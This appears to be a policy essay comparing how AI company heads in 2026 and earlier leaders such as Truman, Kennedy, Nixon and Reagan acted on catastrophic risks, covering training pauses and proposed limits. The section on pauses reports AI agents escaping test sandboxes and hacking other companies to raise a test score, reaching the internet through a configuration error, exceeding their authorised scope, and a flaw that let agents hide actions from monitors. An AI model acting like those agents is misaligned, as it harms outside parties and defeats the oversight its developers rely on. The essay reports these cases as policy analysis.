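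In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby describes American policymakers as trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation going, and thinks these aims conflict. The accord can be seen as an attempt at all three with little sacrifice, because it gives worried voters an auditor without slowing a company down, whatever the president believes about extinction.

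The fourth explanation makes the gap look smaller, because each leader may be doing roughly what his own idea of the danger requires. Someone who thinks of AI risk as crime would trust prosecutors, as Trump does. A minister who fears a misunderstanding between nuclear powers would want a warning channel, and Bessent has worked to set one up. If Xi means by "human control" that the Party should supervise AI companies, then China has already acted, since it has a process for approving the release of advanced models. None of these measures would be enough against the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and briefings that say only that AI is "risky" would not correct the leaders' idea of the danger.

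The new Congress could help show which of these explanations is right. Suppose it passes a law that requires outside tests and delays the release of each new model by a month. Trump puts the American lead at a year, so the law would leave the United States well ahead. If he signed it, his offer to work with Democrats would look sincere. If he vetoed it, fear of a "deep second position" would be a poor explanation, and disbelief in the risk or economic interest would be a better one.

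## How the heads of AI companies act on the risks they describe

The behavior of the heads of the leading AI companies is the closest thing to a test of what informed leaders do. Some have warned about extinction for a decade, some have estimated its probability, and most can stop a training run without a new law or treaty. Dario Amodei, who co-founded and runs Anthropic, was working on AI's risks by 2016, while Trump may never have heard the argument that humans could lose control of AI.

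### Why they built what they feared

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later, in an email to Elon Musk that a lawsuit later made public, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with several others that December. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did, and to help that project instead.

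Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now owned by Google, in 2010. He signed the 2023 extinction statement and has called for an international research body, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to make the last steps to AGI as safe as possible. His proposal is for all developers and doesn't include conditions under which DeepMind would slow down alone. Hassabis also answers to Google's management, so he is less free to stop than the heads of the other companies.

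Musk said in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon" and later put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10% to 20%. In March 2023 he and the other signatories of an open letter asked every laboratory to pause its largest training runs for at least six months. That July he launched his own AI company, xAI, and said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but thought a pause was unrealistic.

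Amodei trained as a biologist and hoped AI would help cure diseases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can lower that chance by being careful. In the two-power example, the leaders could only estimate the risk d. Amodei thinks they can also lower it, so a high estimate is a reason to build more carefully as well as a reason not to build.

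Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic on the argument that AI is better developed in safer hands. He added that a careful company could lead its rivals to improve their own safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when recruits say they joined because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, though outsiders can't easily check this claim. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

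Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

That promise is only useful if the company recognises the danger in time. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that if AI safety proved essentially unsolvable, nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI. It also warned that this situation might look like a much safer one until very powerful systems existed. A company that waits for evidence that safety is unsolvable could therefore find it only after building such a system.

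RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of doom at around 15% to 25%. RogerDearnaley thinks continuing can be rational at those odds. If things go well 80% of the time when Anthropic builds AI quickly, but only 60% of the time when a rival does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. This argument depends on the 20-point gap, which reflects Anthropic's own view of how much safer it is than a rival, the kind of estimate that the unilateralist's curse distorts. Another commenter expects Amodei to put the risk very low, possibly under 1%, if Anthropic builds AGI first.

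### From a dropped pledge to a call to slow down

In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay that warned of a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage from superhuman AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have such a lead.

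On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). "Automated AI development" means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026). A day later, the letter had 1,224 signatories, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

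The letter calls for the ability to slow down if that becomes necessary, but it doesn't commit any company to slowing down, so signing it required little of an executive. It does show that many people who know the technology well want a way to check that a rival has slowed down too, which they need according to the view about conditional restraint.

On 12 September, Amodei went further and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's advice to move fast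 at first and slow down once there is a system to study.

Amodei had changed his mind because AI was starting to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His policy changed after his view of the danger did, which is evidence that his beliefs affect what he does. But the competition was changing too, and that may also explain the new policy. RogerDearnaley suspects that American companies had become less worried about China catching up.

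The plan in the essay has three steps. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee so they can check whether it follows its own safety rules. Anthropic committed to this alone. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei says some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on the chips China can buy.

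Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither he nor Musk, who replied "Dario is right", endorsed the full plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would protect the public from misuse, but the company could still use it to build the next one. Withholding models would also make progress harder for rivals to see, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model makes an agreement harder to keep.

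### What each pause stopped

OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Heath reported on 18 August that the company had also moved resources to safety, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

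Anthropic then halted some of its own reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised action on the internet from test environments, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later,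 METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, said that an earlier pilot review had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every such flaw in its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified this.

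Reuters also reported in late September that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Amodei announced the most recent slowdown on 30 November, saying that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay did not follow an incident. Amodei said the company had decided to require better alignment and better protection against theft than it then had.

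| Company and month (2026) | What stopped | For how long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release; its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Its agents broke into other companies |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Its agents acted without permission on the internet |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model got internet access |
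| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given when Reuters reported it | The model overstepped its limits in tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | None; a higher standard for safety and security |

None of these decisions depended on a rival doing the same, which counts against the strictest form of the view that leaders never slow down alone. But a company whose agents break into other businesses has to stop them to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers, whatever its head thinks about extinction. Airlines likewise ground a type of aircraft after a crash so that they can keep flying. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted as a leap toward AGI, 16 days after announcing its August pause.

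Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, since the company held back a more capable model before anything had gone wrong. The delay resembles what the dropped pledge would have required, though this time the company chose both the standard and the date. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China kept up its pace, the delay would use up about a ninth to a quarter of a lead that size. Six weeks is also about a ninth of one year, the shorter of the periods he thought would greatly reduce the risk.

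A LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and had other work for its computers, so that waiting to start the next set would barely slow it down. Another commenter replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on such a public false claim. Amodei conceded in a note that smaller-scale research had continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He also said that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and security, that more than 100 others were following, and that the delay would continue if security wasn't good enough by January. Embedded evaluators could check these claims by comparing how much computing power and staff time went to capabilities before and during the delay.

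### The limits they proposed in November

Amodei's second essay also proposed a federal law under which a government agency or licensed third party would test models and could block their training or release. To limit how fast AI can improve itself, a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains.

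Anthropic adopted a shorter version without waiting for the law. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on better models. The two rules may not cover exactly the same models, but the difference roughly shows how much Amodei's restraint depends on his rivals. He will accept a two-week wait while they are free to ignore it, and one four to six times as long if the law binds them too.

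Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied the same day with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that people could lose control of even an AI that shared human values if they could no longer understand it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Altman had long favoured acceleration, and wrote that supporting limits was "not a natural position for me", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

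OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent, on average, to choosing the next word from ten equally likely words, so lower is better. The score depends on the test text and how the model divides words into pieces. Diario TI reports that Pachocki, who proposed the measure, admitted that it is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its AI much more capable without crossing a threshold.

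The essay states that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the essay doesn't specify the first limit, name anyone to check it or set a penalty for breaking it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the essay, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of what binds OpenAI today, but Altman has said publicly that there is a kind of superintelligence his company should never build, and employees and legislators can hold him to that.

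### Colleagues and rivals who disagree

Some people inside the companies think their leaders are still racing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. NDTV reported that he lost money by leaving before his shares vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

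Hubinger and Coxon worked at the same company and seem to share a view of the risk, but Coxon left while Hubinger stayed and kept working on the problem. Hubinger's statement also shows how much Amodei's promise to stop leaves open. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but having no plan yet is very different from believing that.

Two days before Coxon left, Pachocki had written that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". He thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly continue at maximum speed "for much longer". On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a step toward AI that improves itself. Pachocki understands the risks in the way Yudkowsky and Soares hope a leader will, but he still left room for his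 company to continue at full speed for a while.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he cited Meta's delay of a model. He seems to think each company can hold back its own unsafe products. That works if an accident mostly harms the company that causes it. But in the NBER model of competing firms, one firm's mistake destroys them all, so each spends too little on safety.

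### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many people doubt that the executives mean what they say, since a frightening warning can also advertise the product. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement". Strict rules could also help the companies that ask for them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, UA.News reports, so it can pay for audits that a small competitor could not. Limiting how fast every company develops AI would tend to keep the leading companies ahead.

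The blogger saanyaojha acknowledges this familiar charge in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* and rejects it. She sees Amodei as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming. The dates support her view better than her impression of his character does. Altman's 2015 post came before OpenAI existed, and Amodei was working on AI's risks years before he had a company to promote. The law Amodei proposes would also let an outside body block Anthropic's own models. None of this rules out a commercial motive today, since a person can sincerely hold a belief that has become profitable.

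Lobbying is a better test of leaders' intentions than their essays. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios. A few days later, Altman promised to let in embedded evaluators. A company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, which it can't do with a law. A leader who wanted outside checks to restrain rivals should therefore prefer the law, so this lobbying suggests that OpenAI also wants to keep its own options open.

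### Presidents are in a different position

The founders' decision to build AGI is weaker evidence of how presidents would act than it seems, because most people who thought AGI too dangerous never became founders. The founders' fortunes and reputations also depend on continuing to build it. Presidents didn't get their jobs by believing that AGI would be safe in their hands, and they may be easier to persuade.

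A company head who wants to stop also has less power than the title suggests. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within a week. If a head halted work on AGI, investors might look for a replacement and researchers might take what they know to a competitor. Amodei has said in an interview that many trillions of dollars of capital are lined up against him when he proposes even slight limits.

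So the companies ask governments to slow everyone down. On the day Coxon left Anthropic, Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the administration's answer: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." But a law could end the race among American companies without Beijing's consent, which no company head can do. By Amodei's figures, though, a three-month delay for all of them would usually use up at least a quarter of their lead over China.

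## How past leaders acted when told of catastrophic risks

Bessent's reason for not pausing AI is an old one. In January 1950 President Truman asked his advisers whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. They said it could, and he ordered American work on one to go ahead. Other leaders have held back after hearing about dangers on a similar scale. For several of these decisions, documents show what experts told the leader and what the leader then did.

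### A bomb that might ignite the air

In 1942 the physicists planning the American atomic bomb realised that its heat might make light atoms fuse and release more energy. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. As Nautilus retells Compton's later account, they asked whether the bomb could start a reaction in the hydrogen of the oceans or the nitrogen of the air that would burn the whole planet. They also feared that Germany was working on its own bomb.

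Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the risk had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. If this is accurate, Compton set a maximum acceptable risk of extinction during a race against Nazi Germany, and was ready to lose the race if the risk exceeded it.

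There are good reasons to doubt the figure. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces "three parts in a million" to Buck's article, but Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large. Buck was also writing 14 years after the first test. Hans Bethe, who worked on the original calculations, insisted that there had never been any such probability because the physics made ignition "simply impossible". Compton may have been allowing for a mistake in the calculations, a sensible concern for an administrator, or he may have remembered a firm "no" as a very small probability.

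Compton's limit of three in a million is strict by today's standards. In the IST survey, the strictest range that respondents could choose for acceptable catastrophic risk was "below 1%", and 1% is more than 3,000 times Compton's limit. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. Compton could therefore have defended the test even if the risk had been as high as his limit, provided he counted only people then alive.

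The limit was never tested, because the calculations allowed the project to continue. If they had shown a real danger, stopping the American project would not have removed it, because a German bomb would have posed the same risk of igniting the atmosphere. Compton would have had a reason to tell the Germans. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a nuclear reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star. But Germany cut back its programme in 1942 mainly because officials didn't expect a bomb in time to affect the war.

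Compton was also a scientist managing other scientists and could follow the argument himself. There is little evidence that President Roosevelt ever considered the question.

### Stimson's warning and the Baruch Plan

In September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, Secretary of War Henry Stimson warned Truman in a memorandum that the bomb could start a secret arms race "of a rather desperate character". He thought the United States could avoid this only by inviting the Soviet Union into a partnership. He wanted to approach Moscow privately, because he thought distrust would make the Soviets less trustworthy. At his last cabinet meeting, two colleagues supported him and others dismissed the idea as a pipe dream. Gordon Arneson, secretary of the wartime committee on the bomb, read the memorandum aloud in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. He didn't know of any opinion from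 Truman on the proposal.

Truman took the problem of controlling atomic energy to the United Nations. His government based its proposal on *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, 1946), written by a board that included Oppenheimer. Under the proposal, an international agency would own and run every dangerous facility, from uranium mines to reactors. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan in June 1946 and added a clause that would stop any great power from vetoing the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban first and no inspections.

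Arneson served on the American delegation, so he was hardly a neutral witness. He told the Truman Library that Moscow would never have accepted anything that opened its territory, and cited the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's later explanation that inspectors would have seen how weak the country was. Baruch's clause about the veto was easy for the Soviets to attack, and about 15 years later Baruch admitted to Arneson that it had been a mistake, but Arneson thought the plan would have failed even without the clause. He conceded that the United States would also have found the plan difficult to live with. The United States kept making bombs and testing them in the Pacific during the talks.

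Closer study also made verification look harder. A Canadian general, Andrew McNaughton, led a group that examined uranium mining and refining. He first thought that countries could keep their own mines. After three weeks he decided that international ownership had to start with the mines, because a country that hid some of its ore could go on to hide much more. Britain meanwhile argued that countries should be free to develop nuclear power, and Arneson learned only afterwards that Britain had already begun a secret weapons programme.

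Leaders on both sides had seen what the bomb did to two cities, so ignorance of the weapon doesn't explain why the plan failed. In the earlier two-power example, the weaker power gains more from a mutual halt. The Soviet Union was the weaker power but refused, partly because this halt would have left the Americans as the only people who knew how to build a bomb. China could have the same objection to stopping AI development while American companies are ahead.

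### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and politicians called for a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer now chaired the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, which built the country's nuclear weapons. At the end of October, the committee met the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and intelligence officials before considering what to recommend (General Advisory Committee, 1949). All eight members present opposed developing the bomb, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* quotes their hope that it could be avoided "by one means or another". Six opposed it whatever the Soviets did. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, would have given it up only if the Soviets promised to do the same, although they described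 its effect as "almost one of genocide" in an addendum quoted by the Nuclear Museum.

The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, then sent Truman a memorandum, printed with his covering letter in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*. Truman learned from it that:

- A Super would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb, and had a better than even chance of working.
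- Perhaps ten of them might pollute the earth's atmosphere to a dangerous extent. The commission gave no probability, but hoped for a tentative answer soon.
- The Soviets could probably build one in about the same time as the Americans, who would need at least three years.
- The United States might be more vulnerable to it than the Soviet Union, because a ship could carry a bomb too large for any aircraft.
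- By 1956 the Super might not let the United States destroy much more territory than its ordinary atomic bombs could.

Three of the five commissioners recommended against building the Super. Lilienthal argued that the existing stockpile deterred an attack, and that the Super would destroy little in the Soviet Union that ordinary atomic bombs couldn't. Another commissioner, Gordon Dean, feared giving Moscow a monopoly. He suggested first telling the Soviets secretly that the United States did not want to build the weapon and proposing international controls, then going ahead if they refused. The fifth, Lewis Strauss, had joined Dean's suggestion, but two weeks later he urged Truman to proceed at the highest priority. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) reasoned that the Soviets were technically able to build the bomb and that a "government of atheists" was unlikely to be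 talked out of it.

Truman complained that the military was "blitzing" him into a decision on the hydrogen bomb, but History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* finds little sign that he seriously doubted what he would decide. On 31 January 1950 he met Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defense and asked them whether the Soviets could build the bomb. They said yes, and he replied that he had no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes by Lilienthal's account. *Truman announces development of H-bomb* (2010) mentions another shock from those months, the discovery that Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist on the American bomb project, had spied for Moscow.

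Truman was cautious in public. He said that work would "continue" until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). His letter to Lilienthal that day asked the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible, according to Nonpro Archive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). By early March, however, he had secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books. The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one in November 1955.

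Herbert York, a physicist who later directed an American nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically right. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he imagined what would have happened if Truman had refused to pursue the weapon. In his most probable alternative, as summarised by the historical blog Nuclear Secrecy, the United States would still have built improved atomic bombs, including a very large one that used no fusion, so it would not have been defenceless even if the Soviets had got the hydrogen bomb first. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, gave the best-known opposing argument. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have built the bomb anyway.

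York and Sakharov could both be right, since American restraint might not have stopped the Soviets but might still have done little harm to the United States. Neither can show how Moscow would have answered a secret offer like Dean's, because Truman never made one. Truman had also learned from the memorandum that the United States could probably detect the first Soviet test, so he could have offered a mutual ban on testing hydrogen bombs without needing inspectors on Soviet soil. He asked only whether the Soviets could build the bomb. In Tan's terms, he treated the rival as certain to go ahead, which makes the size of the catastrophe irrelevant.

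### Kennedy's odds in the Cuban missile crisis

President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to bomb them. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and later secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. On 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles.

Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president later put the odds of the Soviets going to war over the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". This is among the highest probabilities of disaster that any head of government is known to have given while in office. But the figure comes from Sorensen's recollection, and it refers to war, which might not have become nuclear. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought in hindsight that the chance of nuclear war had been closer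 to one in a hundred, which he still considered far too high.

Rendall and colleagues use the crisis as an example of a government that risked nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Kennedy raced in that sense, since he could have left the missiles in place. But he also rejected the more dangerous responses and made a concession to end the crisis, and his fear of war probably affected both choices. He didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba also had about 100 smaller nuclear weapons for use against an invasion, so an attack would have been even more dangerous than his alarming estimate suggested.

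The crisis is also the closest example in these cases to the "warning shots" that Tan discusses. Within a year the two countries had set up a hotline and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. They did not ban underground tests, which were harder to detect, and the Soviet arsenal grew more than tenfold over the next quarter century.

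### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969, after his government had spent months reviewing the biological weapons programme, President Nixon renounced the weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, without asking the Soviet Union to do the same. Scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson warned that germs were unpredictable, could spread beyond their targets, and might give small countries a cheap means of mass killing. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted to give up the weapons, but the Joint Chiefs preferred to keep the option. *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, describes several motives, including Nixon's wish to look like a peacemaker during the Vietnam War.

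Nixon didn't think he was giving up much. According to his speechwriter William Safire, he said that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Meselson's argument about small countries gave him another reason, because a superpower benefits if weapons of mass destruction stay expensive. Nixon did show unilateral restraint, but he had a more reliable weapon.

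More than 100 countries eventually joined a 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and assumed the Americans were cheating too. Nixon's example did not persuade them to stop, and Sakharov thought American restraint on the hydrogen bomb would have failed to stop the Soviet Union in the same way.

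### Reagan and the missile treaty

Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 and greatly increased military spending. He also hated nuclear weapons, and in November 1981 he offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. Many people thought the offer was designed for Moscow to refuse.

In October 1983 Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". The following month NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet officials feared it was cover for a real attack. Reagan later wrote that he had been surprised that Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. In January 1984 he gave a gentler speech about the Soviet Union. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), argues that fear of an accidental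 war changed his policy. The timing supports her argument, because the speech came before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985.

But a change of tone wasn't enough to produce a treaty. When Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in 1986, they discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons. The talks broke down because Reagan refused Gorbachev's demand to confine the planned American missile defence system to the laboratory. Early in 1987 Gorbachev dropped that demand as a condition for an agreement on medium-range missiles, and the two leaders signed the treaty that December. It eliminated 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, and let each country inspect the other's bases.

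Fear of nuclear war probably explains why Reagan wanted the 1987 agreement to remove intermediate-range missiles better than it explains why he got it. He had wanted to remove these missiles since 1981, and the largest change by 1987 was on the Soviet side. The agreement covered only a few per cent of the two countries' nuclear warheads, and each country could still destroy the other with what remained.

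### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The US Environmental Protection Agency projected that, without limits on CFCs, ozone loss would cause more than three million extra skin cancer deaths among Americans alive then or born by 2075. In September 1987 two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

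They acted before the science was settled. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that they deliberately set aside the Antarctic findings because nobody had yet proved the cause. Acting early was a real answer to the "evidence dilemma", but it would have cost a modest amount if they had been wrong. The chemical company DuPont had said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling.

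During the treaty negotiations Britain, home to the large CFC producer ICI, argued for weaker limits than the United States wanted. Margaret Thatcher became a prominent supporter of stronger limits afterwards. She hosted an international conference on ozone in 1989, and countries meeting in London the next year agreed to phase out CFCs completely. People often credit her training as a research chemist for Britain's part in the treaty, but these dates only partly support that. Her training may have helped her accept the evidence quickly once it was clear, though by then substitutes were also much closer to the market.

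The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join. A country that stayed out would therefore lose customers instead of taking over the market from countries that limited production, so it had much less to gain than usual by refusing to join.

### What went with restraint

| Decision | The danger, as leaders heard it | What holding back would cost | Could they check on others? | Choice |
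|---|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test, 1945 | The air igniting, at odds of three in a million or none | A weapon for winning the war | No | Went ahead |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | A desperate arms race | The American monopoly, or a Soviet bomb | Only with inspectors whom Moscow refused | No agreement |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Vast destruction, perhaps a polluted atmosphere | A bomb that Moscow might get first | Tests, but not research | Went ahead |
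| Cuba, 1962 | War, at odds between one in three and even | Accepting Soviet missiles nearby | Yes, from the air | Ran the risk, then compromised |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Uncontrollable disease, and cheap weapons for small states | Little | No | Stopped alone |
| Medium-range missiles, 1987 | Nuclear war | One kind of missile among many | Yes, with inspectors | Mutual ban |
| Ozone, 1987 | Millions of cancer deaths | The price of new chemicals | Largely, from production and trade | Mutual cuts |

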